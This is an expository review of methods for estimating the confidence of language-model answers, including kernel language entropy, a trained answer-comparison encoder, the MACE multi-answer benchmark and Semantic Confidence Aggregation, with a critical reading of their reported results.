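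Another way to summarize the matrix is to divide its eigenvalues by their sum and compute the entropy of the resulting values. The eigenvalues here are 2, 1 and 0, so the result is again 0.64. Unlike clustering, this also works when the ratings lie between 0 and 1. Researchers usually apply it to cosine similarities between embeddings, which are 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

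Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, developed a summary that uses partial similarity in entailment ratings. They object that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as from "house". Their method treats the answers as a network whose links have strengths $W$, taken from the entailment model's probabilities. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of each answer's total link strength and $L = D - W$, the method computes

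$$K = \frac{e^{-tL}}{\operatorname{Tr}(e^{-tL})}, \qquad \mathrm{KLE}(x) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

where $\operatorname{Tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K$. The exponential is called a heat kernel because it spreads similarity along the links as heat would spread in time $t$. For 20 answers and $t = 0.3$, the entropy is 3.00 nats if every link has strength 0, 2.12 if every link has strength 0.5, and 0.32 if every link has strength 1. Semantic entropy would have to treat the middle case as either one meaning or twenty. Nikitin and colleagues prove that their measure includes semantic entropy as a special case, but the extra flexibility doesn't always help. Raveendran and colleagues found that on TriviaQA its AUROC was slightly below that of semantic entropy for all four of their models.

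### Tests of ready-made comparisons

Hoche and colleagues tested the ways of comparing answers that existing methods borrow from other tasks. They used Llama-3.1-8B's answers to questions from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions with short reference answers, and built pairs that should be easy to judge with a good comparison. Each test has 1,000 pairs except the one on internal states, which has 491.

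| Comparison | Pairs | Correct rating | Mean rating | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence encoder | Same wording, key fact changed | low | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Model's internal states | Different facts, same last four words | low | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Entailment model | Shortest and longest correct answer | high | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Entailment model | Correct sentence and bare reference answer | high | 0.27 | 0.57 |

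*The last column gives the ratings of the encoder that Hoche and colleagues trained, described below.*

A sentence encoder turns a text into an embedding that reflects its overall topic and content. Two sentences that name different authors for *On the Origin of Species* but agree on everything else, including the publication date, share most of their content. The encoder's input doesn't include the question, so nothing in it indicates that the author's name matters more than the date.

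This comparison uses activations from the model that wrote the answers, taken from the final layer at the last token of each answer. The model computes those activations to predict the next token, so they depend strongly on the words just before it. "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" and "Jack Nicholson played the role in the film" are different answers to a question about who played the Joker, but they end with the same words. Sampled answers rarely have such similar endings while differing in correctness, so this test has fewer pairs.

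Entailment models also make the opposite error, separating answers that agree. Suppose one answer is "Charles Darwin" and another says that Darwin wrote the book and published it in 1859. The first follows from the second, but the second doesn't follow from the first because of the added date, so the two-way test puts them in different clusters. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar case, in which they asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others only the year. The method treated these as different meanings and wrongly reported high uncertainty.

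But extra detail can't fully explain the 0.29, which is the average of the entailment probabilities in both directions. If entailment failed only from the short answer to the long one, the average would be about 0.5, so the model must often give the other direction a low probability too. Hoche and colleagues point out that entailment models are trained on complete, well-formed sentences, and a bare name is not one. The low rating for a correct sentence paired with a bare reference answer supports this explanation.

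These pairs were chosen to be hard, so we can't infer from the averages how often a comparison fails on ordinary samples. A threshold can separate equivalent answers from contradictory ones only if the equivalent answers score higher. The sentence encoder that rated contradictory answers at 0.91 gave an average of only 0.36 to a correct sentence and its bare reference answer, so no threshold could sort both kinds of pair correctly.

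### An encoder that reads the question

Hoche and colleagues replaced these comparisons with a sentence encoder trained to recognise when two answers to a question agree. It reads the question together with one answer and produces an embedding $\phi$ of length 1. The rating for two answers is the inner product of their embeddings, $\langle \phi_i, \phi_j \rangle$. The encoder processes each answer once, so 20 answers need 20 passes, whereas an entailment model that compares every pair in both directions needs 380. In their experiments with semantic entropy, comparison time fell from 1.18 to 0.03 seconds per question.

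Labelling pairs of answers as equivalent or different by hand would be expensive, so they used correctness as a substitute. They sampled ten answers to each of 3,160 NQ-Open questions from Llama-3.1-8B, and an LLM judge compared each answer with the reference. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two correct answers and one incorrect answer. A training example, called a triplet, consists of a correct answer (the anchor, $a$), another correct answer ($+$) and an incorrect one ($-$) to the same question. For a batch of $B$ triplets, training minimises

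$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B}\Bigl[\langle \phi_k^{a}, \phi_k^{-}\rangle - \langle \phi_k^{a}, \phi_k^{+}\rangle + 0.2\Bigr]_+$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces a negative value with zero. If the anchor's similarity is 0.9 to the correct answer and 0.6 to the incorrect one, the loss is zero and the encoder has nothing to correct. If its similarity to the incorrect answer is 0.8, the loss is 0.1, and training pushes that answer away from the anchor or pulls the correct one closer.

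The encoder's performance depends heavily on which incorrect answers are used to train it. Hoche and colleagues tested variants of the encoder with the eigenvalue summary and averaged AUROC over all their models and datasets. The untrained encoder scored 0.679. Training only on pairs of correct answers lowered this to 0.650. Adding answers to unrelated questions as the incorrect ones gave 0.705, and using incorrect answers to the same question gave 0.759. An encoder can separate answers to unrelated questions by topic alone, but two answers to the same question often differ only in the fact the question asks about.

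Reading the question contributes less. When Hoche and colleagues removed it from both training and testing, AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.742.

### What improves, and what doesn't

They then put the trained encoder into seven existing uncertainty scores without changing the summaries. They tested three text models on three sets of questions and three image-reading models on three sets of questions about images, which makes 18 combinations and, with seven scores each, 126 comparisons. AUROC rose in 120 of them. Three of the six exceptions are for the average entropy of single tokens, a score that doesn't compare answers and uses the encoder only to weight the tokens. The other three are for kernel language entropy on a set of adversarial questions about images.

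None of the test questions came from NQ-Open, and none of the six models produced the training answers, so the improvement extends beyond the training data.

| Score on TriviaQA | AUROC, original | AUROC, new encoder | ECE, original | ECE, new encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.577 | 0.840 | 0.212 | 0.133 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.583 | 0.840 | 0.212 | 0.135 |
| Kernel language entropy (heat kernel) | 0.747 | 0.855 | 0.127 | 0.140 |
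| Eigenvalues, sentence encoder | 0.785 | 0.852 | 0.129 | 0.141 |

*Averages over three text models.*

The table supports the claim that how answers are compared matters more than how those comparisons are summarized. The four scores differ by up to 0.208 in AUROC with their original comparisons, but by at most 0.015 with a shared one. Averaged over all 18 combinations, the two scores that use clusters still lag by about 0.03. This may be due to the threshold above which two answers count as equivalent, which Hoche and colleagues fixed at 0.5 to avoid tuning on the test data. At 0.7, the average AUROC of discrete semantic entropy would have risen from 0.724 to 0.751, close to the 0.756 of kernel language entropy.

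Calibration improved less consistently. The new encoder made kernel language entropy with the heat kernel much better at ranking TriviaQA answers, but ECE rose from 0.127 to 0.140. The increase for each of the three models is smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 0.025, so the TriviaQA results alone do not show that calibration got worse, but ECE also rose on three of the other five datasets.

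Hoche and colleagues converted the scores to confidences with a transformation fitted on separate data, so ECE depends on both the scores and how well the transformation fits. Even a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy brings ECE close to zero, so an ECE of 0.14 after fitting suggests that the transformation suits these scores poorly. The experiments show that the encoder improves ranking, but they provide little evidence about whether a confidence of 0.8 would mean 80% accuracy.

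### Why the starting point is so low

The rise from 0.577 to 0.840 is large partly because 0.577 is unusually low. Raveendran and colleagues measured between 0.767 and 0.791 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA. Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and task, not just TriviaQA.

The choice of models explains at most part of the gap. Semantic entropy scored 0.672 with Qwen2.5-7B, 0.602 with Mistral-7B and 0.458 with Phi-3.5-mini. But Farquhar and colleagues also tested a Mistral model with seven billion parameters, and their averages for every model family were between 0.78 and 0.81. The score for Phi-3.5-mini is below chance, so correct answers tended to have slightly higher semantic entropy than incorrect ones. Differences in length or detail could produce this pattern, but it is hard to see how real disagreement about facts could.

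Answer length differed greatly between the studies. Raveendran and colleagues asked for answers "as briefly as possible" and cut off replies at 50 tokens. The single-sentence answers in the 2024 study averaged 96 characters. Hoche and colleagues asked only for an answer and deliberately set no limit on its length or form. Long answers can each add a different correct detail, so a strict entailment test may put almost every answer in its own cluster. Semantic entropy would then be close to its maximum on both easy and hard questions.

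Other results fit this explanation. Kernel language entropy uses the same entailment model but keeps its probabilities instead of converting them into yes-or-no decisions. It scored 0.747 on TriviaQA in the experiment by Hoche and colleagues, not far below the 0.762 to 0.783 that Raveendran and colleagues found with brief answers. The untrained sentence encoder scored 0.785. Evidently, the sampled answers contained enough information to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, but converting the entailment model's probabilities into yes-or-no decisions discarded much of it. The use of string probabilities can't be responsible, because discrete semantic entropy ignores them and did almost as badly.

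The way the question enters the entailment test may also matter. Kuhn and colleagues put the question in front of both answers. The formula that Hoche and colleagues give puts it only in front of the first:

$$x \wedge y_i \models y_j$$

If their program follows this formula, the entailment model must judge whether a bare phrase such as "Charles Darwin", which is not a statement, follows from a question and an answer. General-purpose language models, which Farquhar and colleagues also used for this test, may judge such fragments more accurately. But Raveendran and colleagues obtained their much higher scores with an entailment model of the same type, DeBERTa, so the type of model is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. Answer length is the better-supported explanation, though only an experiment that varied length alone could confirm it.

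The eigenvalue score gives a fairer estimate of what the training adds, because it uses the same encoder before and after training. Its AUROC on TriviaQA rose by 0.067, from 0.785 to 0.852. That is about a quarter of the gain for semantic entropy, but still substantial. Hoche and colleagues did not test the encoder on brief answers, where ready-made comparisons make fewer mistakes, so the gain may be smaller.

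### When correct answers differ

The training method assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, and that a correct answer never means the same as an incorrect one. The first assumption fails for "Which hormone helps to regulate blood sugar?" "Insulin" and "glucagon" are both correct, so training could teach the encoder to give them similar representations. But the encoder needs to distinguish them for "Which hormone lowers blood sugar?", where only "insulin" is correct. Because its input includes the question, the encoder could in principle learn the difference, but its training data doesn't mark which questions have several answers.

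The second assumption fails when the judge makes a mistake. If it rejects "EBV" as a match for "Epstein–Barr virus", training pushes apart two names for the same virus. Both problems are probably rare on TriviaQA, where most questions ask for one named thing and the references include many aliases. They could be more serious for questions that ask for an example, a cause or a member of a group.

Training on correctness never teaches the encoder to place two incorrect answers close together, because they may be wrong in different ways. The encoder might therefore learn to group paraphrases of correct answers but not paraphrases of the same error. Repeated errors would then look like disagreement, which would raise AUROC, but the score would no longer measure agreement.

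Hoche and colleagues reply that the encoder never receives correctness labels as input, so it learns whether answers are equivalent rather than whether they are true. In their example, two ways of saying that Paris is the capital of France get a similarity of 0.975, and the same two sentences with Madrid in place of Paris get 0.980. This is only one example, and the wording within each pair is almost identical. A test on many repeated errors, worded in different ways, would be more convincing.

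### When a single answer is reworded

Confidence scores computed from a single answer avoid the comparison problem, but they can change when the answer is reworded. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measured this effect for nine models on four sets of questions, including TriviaQA. They sampled ten answers per question, used GPT-4o to group them by meaning, and calculated the standard deviation of the scores within the largest group. For a good score, this should be low. They also measured sensitivity, roughly how much more the scores differ between the largest and smallest groups than within the largest. Sensitivity should be high for a score that responds to meaning.

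| Source of confidence | Standard deviation within a meaning | Sensitivity to a change of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.027 | 0.194 |
| Token probability, rescaled to fit accuracy | 0.006 | 0.045 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.007 | 0.065 |
| P(True) | 0.015 | 0.229 |
| Classifier trained to predict correctness | 0.008 | 0.072 |
| Random numbers | 0.246 | 0.091 |

*Averages over nine models. The standard deviation is 1 minus the stability score that Xia and colleagues report.*

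On average, confidence hardly changes with wording, but the averages probably understate the effect of rewording. The largest group of equivalent answers often contains several identical strings, whose confidence can't differ, and the prompts asked for short answers. For one question whose correct answer was "Ovary", GPT-4o's token probabilities ranged from 0.44 to 0.80 across equivalent answers such as "The ovary." and "Ovary". The incorrect answer "Fallopian" had a probability of 0.75, higher than some of the correct answers.

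A score can also be stable because it doesn't depend on the answer. In the same example, verbalized confidence was 0.90 for every correct wording and 0.95 for the incorrect answer, "Fallopian". P(True) separated the correct wordings from the incorrect answer, with 1.00 for each correct wording and 0.00 for "Fallopian". Only P(True) and unscaled token probability were more sensitive to meaning than random numbers were.

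Xia and colleagues left out sampling-based methods because their measurements already require several samples. Agreement gives every answer in a meaning cluster the same confidence, so rewording an answer doesn't change its confidence if the comparison is right. If the comparison separates "Charles Darwin" from a longer sentence naming him, the same fact gets two different confidences. Semantic entropy gives one value to the whole question, whichever answer the model returns.

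Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of random difficulty, with ten answers each, and gave every answer to a question the same confidence, equal to its chance of being correct. This score had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, although it could not separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Semantic entropy with the trained encoder had an AUROC of 0.840 on TriviaQA, but a value that high doesn't show that a score can be used to choose between two answers to the same question.

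## Questions with several correct answers: the MACE benchmark

Agreement between a model's answers can mislead even when every judgment of whether two answers mean the same thing is right. "Insulin" and "glucagon" both correctly answer "Which hormone helps to regulate blood sugar?", but they differ in meaning, so a model that alternates between them has low agreement.

### Why agreement falls

Suppose a question has $k$ correct answers and a model gives them a total probability of $c$, in equal shares. Then

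$$P(\text{a sample is correct}) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{c}{k} = c, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{agreement of one correct answer}] = \frac{c}{k}$$

With $c = 0.9$, the average agreement of a correct answer is 0.9 if it is the only one, 0.45 if there are two and 0.15 if there are six. In all three cases, a sampled answer has a 90% chance of being correct. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because it only brings the measured agreement closer to $c/k$.

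Agreement is too low by $c - c/k$. This shortfall grows with $k$ and with $c$, so it is larger for models that answer correctly more often. On a question with six correct answers, it is 0.25 for a model with $c = 0.3$ and 0.75 for a model with $c = 0.9$.

Semantic entropy has the same problem. If a model splits the probability $c$ equally over $k$ meanings instead of putting it all on one, the entropy rises by $c \log k$. For $c = 0.9$, the increase is 0.62 nats with two correct answers and 1.61 nats with six.

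Real models spread their probability in this way, though not in equal shares. *MAQA* (2024), an earlier benchmark of questions with several answers, gives the example of a version of the open model Mistral that was asked which countries have Mediterranean coastlines. The model divided its token probability among answers that included Italy, Spain and Greece.

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two questions about headaches. The first is "What is the active ingredient in Tylenol for headaches?" Of 20 sampled answers, 18 are the correct answer, "acetaminophen", so its agreement is 0.9. The second is "What is an over-the-counter drug I can take for a headache?" Again 18 of 20 samples are correct, but six are "acetaminophen" and twelve are "ibuprofen".

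Wang and colleagues give the confidence for the second question as 0.3, which is the agreement of "acetaminophen". If the model returned "ibuprofen" instead, the confidence would be 0.6. A system that withheld every answer with a confidence below 0.7 would show the answer about Tylenol but withhold either headache drug, even though the model was right equally often on the two questions.

### Building MACE

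To measure this effect, Wang and colleagues needed questions whose correct answers they could list in full. A request such as "Tell me a great scientist in 2025" is unsuitable because nobody can list every correct answer. They also needed to control the number of correct answers, which existing question sets did not let them do.

The MACE (Multi-Answer Confidence Estimation) benchmark has 12,000 factual questions in six domains: awards, political offices, administrative regions, numbers, rivers and languages. Each domain has 500 questions with one correct answer, 500 with two, 500 with four and 500 with six.

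Fixed rules generate the number questions. For the other five domains, the facts come from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object (for example, a prize, "is officially awarded to" and a winner). Two automatic filters cut the collection by 92.4%. One kept subjects whose Wikipedia pages attract many readers, and the other removed entries with missing or broken fields. Ten experts then checked the rest for errors and gaps and removed another 19% of the subjects. Two experts reviewed each domain independently, with a Cohen's $\kappa$ of 0.94, which measures agreement beyond chance.

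The award questions follow the template "Name one person who received {award} between {lower_year} and {upper_year}". For the Pritzker Prize for architecture and the years 1981 to 1984, the correct answers are James Stirling, Kevin Roche, I. M. Pei and Richard Meier. Narrowing the period to 1983 leaves Pei as the only correct answer.

Number questions work the same way. "Name one square number between 10 and 20" has one correct answer, 16. Raising the upper limit to 30 gives two correct answers, raising it to 50 gives four, and raising it to 90 gives six. Rivers and languages often belong to only one or two countries, so Wang and colleagues combine several of them in one question, for example by asking for a country that any of three rivers flows through.

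A question with a wider range is easier, because it covers more winners and the model has to know only one of them. Wang and colleagues argue instead that questions from the same template are comparable in difficulty. The experiment still works if the difficulty varies, because if a model answers the wider questions correctly more often, a good confidence score should be higher on them.

### Fifteen methods, from one answer to six

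Wang and colleagues tested 15 ways of estimating confidence on nine models, focusing on Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024. For each question, they graded the answer the model produced by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. For the methods based on agreement, they compared 20 more sampled answers.

| Llama-3.1-70B | One correct answer | Six correct answers | Gap, one | Gap, six |
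|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.480 | 0.617 | | |
| Agreement | 0.513 | 0.359 | +0.033 | −0.258 |
| Agreement, weighted by verbalized confidence | 0.503 | 0.364 | +0.023 | −0.253 |
| Average token probability | 0.776 | 0.710 | +0.296 | +0.093 |
| Verbalized, given with the answer | 0.948 | 0.923 | +0.468 | +0.306 |
| Verbalized, with several answers listed | 0.819 | 0.569 | +0.339 | −0.048 |
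| Verbalized, in a second prompt | 0.636 | 0.544 | +0.156 | −0.073 |
| Verbalized, in a second prompt with candidates | 0.645 | 0.568 | +0.165 | −0.049 |
| P(True) | 0.792 | 0.754 | +0.312 | +0.137 |
| P(True) with candidates | 0.881 | 0.878 | +0.401 | +0.261 |

*Mean confidence, and its gap from accuracy. A positive gap means overconfidence. "With candidates" means that the prompt also contains other possible answers. The table leaves out three entropy measures and three close variants of the methods shown.*

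On questions with one correct answer, average agreement is only 0.033 higher than accuracy. On questions with six, accuracy rises to 61.7% but average agreement falls to 0.359, which is 0.258 below accuracy. The ECE of agreement on the six-answer questions is therefore at least 0.258, since ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy.

If the model had split its probability equally among six correct answers, the agreement of a correct answer would have averaged at most 0.17. The measured average of 0.359 also includes incorrect answers, but it suggests that the model usually favours one or two of the correct ones.

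For verbalized confidence, the gap shrinks from 0.468 to 0.306 because the questions become easier and accuracy rises towards the stated confidence, which stays above 0.92 throughout. P(True) with candidates behaves similarly, staying near 0.88 while its gap falls from 0.401 to 0.261. Wang and colleagues describe their main finding as a systematic underestimation of confidence on questions with several answers. That fits the results for agreement, but verbalized confidence and P(True) are still too high on questions with six answers.

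P(True) should be less affected by the $c/k$ problem because its prompt asks whether one proposed answer is correct. "Ibuprofen is a headache drug" and "acetaminophen is a headache drug" can both be true, so their probabilities don't have to sum to 1. With some models, P(True) even rises with the number of correct answers, as it should. For Qwen2.5-32B, it rises from 0.695 with one correct answer to 0.785 with six. For GPT-4o, it rises from 0.643 to 0.704, as estimated by Wang and colleagues by asking the model repeatedly. These results are exceptions to their summary that confidence consistently decreases as the number of answers grows.

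A confidence score that stays steady can still rank answers badly. To test ranking, Wang and colleagues mixed questions with different numbers of correct answers. If a correct answer to a question with six correct answers has an agreement of 0.3, and an incorrect answer to a question with only one has 0.4, agreement ranks the incorrect answer higher. This can happen even if agreement ranks answers well among questions with the same number of correct answers.

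| Llama-3.1-70B | AUROC, one correct answer | AUROC, full mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| Average token probability | 0.809 | 0.738 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.789 | 0.725 |
| P(True) with candidates | 0.760 | 0.711 |
| P(True) | 0.729 | 0.667 |
| Verbalized, given with the answer | 0.584 | 0.558 |
| Verbalized, with several answers listed | 0.607 | 0.484 |

*The full mixture contains questions with one, two, four and six correct answers.*

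On mixed questions, agreement loses 0.049 in AUROC and still ranks answers better than the other 14 methods, so "collapse", the word Wang and colleagues use for all the methods, is too strong for it. Adding only the two-answer questions doesn't lower agreement's AUROC (0.803). Verbalized confidence changes little with the number of answers and is close to chance on mixed questions.

The mixed AUROC also leaves the cause of the drop uncertain because it combines two possible effects. Agreement may rank answers worse because the groups have different numbers of correct answers, or it may rank them worse within the six-answer group.

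### Why some models lose more agreement

As the number of correct answers rises from one to six, agreement falls by 0.154 for Llama-3.1-70B but by only 0.056 for Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how many of the correct answers each model knows. A model that knows only I. M. Pei among the prizewinners will keep answering "I. M. Pei" even when the question covers a longer period, while a model that knows all four winners can alternate between them. The relevant $k$ in the formula $c/k$ is therefore the number of correct answers that the model knows and gives, which may be much smaller than the number on the reference list.

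The results by domain fit this explanation. The model's confidence falls less for administrative regions than for other domains. Administrative regions are the hardest domain, so the model can presumably give fewer of the correct answers there.

To test the explanation more directly, Wang and colleagues define a model's "knowledge coverage" on a question as the number of meaning clusters whose samples have a total probability above 0.1. Larger models have more such clusters than smaller ones, and the difference grows with the number of correct answers. If alternating between known answers lowers agreement, agreement should be lower on questions with higher coverage. The last column of the next table gives the rank correlation between coverage and agreement, on a scale from −1 to 1.

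| Model | Agreement, one answer | Agreement, six answers | Fall | Correlation with coverage, six answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.531 | 0.519 | 0.012 | −0.012 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.654 | 0.598 | 0.056 | −0.516 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.360 | 0.304 | 0.056 | 0.366 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.513 | 0.359 | 0.154 | −0.055 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.601 | 0.565 | 0.036 | −0.544 |
| GPT-4o | 0.701 | 0.526 | 0.175 | −0.684 |
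| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.811 | 0.732 | 0.079 | −0.807 |

In each of the three families with more than one model, agreement falls more for the larger model. But size doesn't predict the fall across families, since agreement falls no more for Qwen2.5-72B than for Llama-3.1-8B.

The correlations give the explanation only mixed support. For Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation is close to zero on six-answer questions, where alternation between correct answers should matter most. For Llama-3.1-8B it is positive, which may be a side effect of the threshold. When a model spreads its probability over many different strings, agreement is very low and every cluster may fall below 0.1, which makes coverage zero.

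Even a strongly negative correlation doesn't show that the model is alternating between *correct* answers, because coverage also counts incorrect clusters. Samples spread over more clusters usually agree less, whether or not those clusters are correct. A better test would be to count the different correct answers among the 20 samples, which MACE's reference lists make possible. Knowledge remains the most plausible reason for the difference between the two Llama models, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

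### Semantic Confidence Aggregation

If correct answers lower each other's agreement, one remedy is to add their confidences together. Wang and colleagues call their version Semantic Confidence Aggregation, or SCA. Like semantic entropy, it adds up the probabilities $p(s)$ of the sampled strings in each meaning cluster $C_m$. It then adds together the clusters whose totals exceed a threshold $\tau$:

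$$P(C_m) = \sum_{s \in C_m} p(s), \qquad \mathrm{SCA} = \sum_{m:\,P(C_m) > \tau} P(C_m)$$

The threshold $\tau$ removes answers that the model may have produced by chance, but it matters very little. For Llama-3.1-70B, AUROC on the full mixture is 0.767 both with $\tau = 0$ and with the best threshold. At $\tau = 0$ every cluster counts, so the score is the sum of the probabilities of all the samples and doesn't require grouping them by meaning.

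Wang and colleagues compared SCA with two variants. One replaces each cluster's probability with its share of the samples, $|C_m|/N$, where $N$ is the number of samples. The other divides each cluster's probability by the total for all clusters. Without a threshold, both variants have an AUROC of exactly 0.50. The clusters' values always add up to 1, as in the headache example, where the shares of the samples are 0.3 for acetaminophen, 0.6 for ibuprofen and 0.1 for the incorrect answers. Every answer therefore gets the same confidence, so every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer is tied.

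A threshold breaks these ties. At 0.25, the count-based variant keeps both headache drugs, discards the incorrect answers and gives 0.9, the share of correct samples. But if a question had six equally common correct answers, each would have a share below 0.17, and the same threshold would discard them all. On the full mixture, this variant reached 0.730 with its best threshold and the normalised variant reached 0.705, both below plain agreement.

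SCA itself did better than plain agreement on all six models for which Wang and colleagues could obtain token probabilities.

| Model | Agreement | SCA, no threshold | Best of the 15 existing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.770 | 0.778 | 0.770 (agreement) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.753 | 0.767 | 0.753 (agreement) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.754 (average token probability) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.752 | 0.771 | 0.760 (average token probability) |
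| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.770 (P(True)) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.758 | 0.784 | 0.775 (token entropy) |

*AUROC on the full mixture.*

SCA improves on agreement by only 0.008 to 0.026, and it also performs worse when the questions are mixed. For Llama-3.1-70B, its AUROC falls from 0.805 on one-answer questions to 0.767 on the full mixture, a drop of 0.038 compared with 0.049 for agreement. If adding up the correct answers had solved the problem, we would expect a smaller drop.

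### Repeated samples bring the penalty back

The reason may be how SCA counts repeated samples. Wang and colleagues note that with 20 samples, the total for a cluster can exceed 1. The probabilities of distinct strings cannot sum to more than 1, so the method must count a string again each time the model produces it.

This changes what the sum measures. If the model produces each string $s$ with the same probability $p(s)$ that enters the sum, then for $N$ samples $s_1, \dots, s_N$ and no threshold,

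$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(s_i)\right] = N \sum_{s} p(s)^2$$

The sum on the right, $\sum_s p(s)^2$, is the probability that two independent samples are the same string. On average, SCA without a threshold is therefore $N$ times a measure of agreement. The measure is strict because it treats "insulin" and "It is insulin" as different.

The headache example shows this effect if we assume that the model's probabilities match the shares of the samples, and that the two incorrect samples are different strings with a probability of 0.05 each. The score is $18 \times 0.9 + 2 \times 0.05 = 16.3$ for the Tylenol question and $12 \times 0.6 + 6 \times 0.3 + 2 \times 0.05 = 9.1$ for the question about headache drugs. SCA ranks the second question much lower even though the model is right equally often on both.

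The penalty is milder than with agreement, however. If $k$ correct answers share a total probability of $c$ equally, and each has only one wording, they contribute

$$N \times k \times \left(\frac{c}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{N c^2}{k}$$

Ranking questions by $c^2/k$ gives the same order as ranking them by $c/\sqrt{k}$, whereas agreement ranks them by $c/k$. For a question with four correct answers, SCA in effect divides $c$ by two, while agreement divides it by four.

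For example, suppose a model is right 90% of the time on a question with two correct answers, and 50% of the time on a question with one, where its errors are all different. Agreement gives the correct answers scores of 0.45 and 0.5, which ranks the two questions in the wrong order. With 20 samples, SCA gives 8.1 and about 5, which ranks them correctly. But if the first question had four correct answers, its SCA score would fall to about 4.05, and the ranking would be wrong again. Such a partial correction would produce a small gain like the one Wang and colleagues measured. It may not be the whole explanation, because real answers have several wordings and unequal shares.

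Counting each distinct string only once would remove the penalty. The two headache questions would then both score 1.0, since $0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05$ and $0.6 + 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.05$ both sum to 1. But incorrect answers would add to the total too. If a model gave "insulin" and "glucagon" a probability of 0.5 each, it would score 1.0 on both "Which hormone helps to regulate blood sugar?" and "Which hormone lowers blood sugar?", even though half the samples for the second question would be wrong.

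SCA as published can't distinguish these two cases either, and gives both a score of 10 with 20 samples. Agreement gives both 0.5. The samples and their probabilities are identical in the two cases, so any formula that uses only these must give both the same score. To tell them apart, a method needs information about whether each answer is correct, or at least whether the question has more than one correct answer. P(True) uses the model's own judgement of an answer, which may be why it beats SCA on Qwen2.5-32B.

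Because SCA adds up all the answers, it also scores the question, like semantic entropy, and not the answer the model returns. It therefore can't help a system choose between "ibuprofen" and a wrong reply.

### What the results say about calibration

Wang and colleagues say SCA has the best calibration, but they base this claim on a comparison of AUROC, which measures discrimination. An SCA score such as 9.1, like a semantic entropy score, is not a probability, so it would need to be converted to one before anyone could measure its calibration.

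The MACE paper tabulates ECE for existing methods on Llama-3.1-70B, but some of the values can't be right for an equal mixture of the four groups of questions. Averaged over the groups, verbalized confidence is 0.937 and accuracy is 0.563, so the ECE of the mixture must be at least 0.37, but the table gives 0.331. The gaps between mean confidence and accuracy are safer evidence, and they show that agreement is badly calibrated on questions with six correct answers.

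Applying the same correction to all questions can't fix the mean gap. Raising every agreement score by 0.258 would remove the average gap on six-answer questions, but it would increase overconfidence on one-answer questions from 0.033 to about 0.29. The correction would have to depend on the number of correct answers, which a system normally doesn't know when it answers a question.

Wang and colleagues note that all the questions are in English and ask for short factual answers, so the results may not carry over to other languages or to long replies with many claims. MACE also depends on complete reference lists, which are easier to compile for prizewinners than for headache drugs.

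The benchmark's equal mix of questions with one, two, four and six correct answers also affects the results. If most questions in practice have one correct answer, SCA has less to correct. On 500 questions from NQ-Open, which Wang and colleagues use as a single-answer test, SCA without a threshold had an AUROC of 0.756 for Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 0.780 for plain agreement.

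## Ambiguous questions and repeated errors: what agreement cannot show

On MACE's six-answer questions, agreement is low even though many of the answers are right. Agreement can also be perfect when every answer is wrong. Each row of the table below shows ten sampled answers to one question.

| Samples | Question | Ten answers | Agreement | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree and are right | Which hormone lowers blood sugar? | 10 insulin | 1.0 | 1.0 |
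| Agree and are wrong | Which hormone lowers blood sugar? | 10 glucagon | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Differ and are all right | Which hormone raises blood sugar? | 5 glucagon, 3 cortisol, 2 adrenaline | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Differ and are mostly wrong | Which hormone lowers blood sugar? | 5 glucagon, 3 cortisol, 2 insulin | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Agreement separates the top row of the table from the bottom row, but it can't separate ten correct answers from ten identical errors, or three correct hormones from a set of guesses. Semantic entropy can't either. It is zero in the top two rows and 1.03 nats in the bottom two. A better entailment model wouldn't help, because the clusters in the table are already correct.

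### Uncertainty in the question and ignorance in the model

Answers can differ because the question allows several answers (*aleatoric* uncertainty) or because the model doesn't know the right one (*epistemic* uncertainty). Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, distinguish the two by whether more training data could reduce the uncertainty. More data could fill a gap in the model's knowledge, but "Which hormone raises blood sugar?" would still have several correct answers.

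A question can also have several answers because its wording is ambiguous. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" The answer is "anagram" if the question is about word puzzles and "dyslexia" if it is about a learning disability. The example comes from AmbigQA, which extends Natural Questions with answers for each reading of a question. Its creators found that more than half of the questions were ambiguous.

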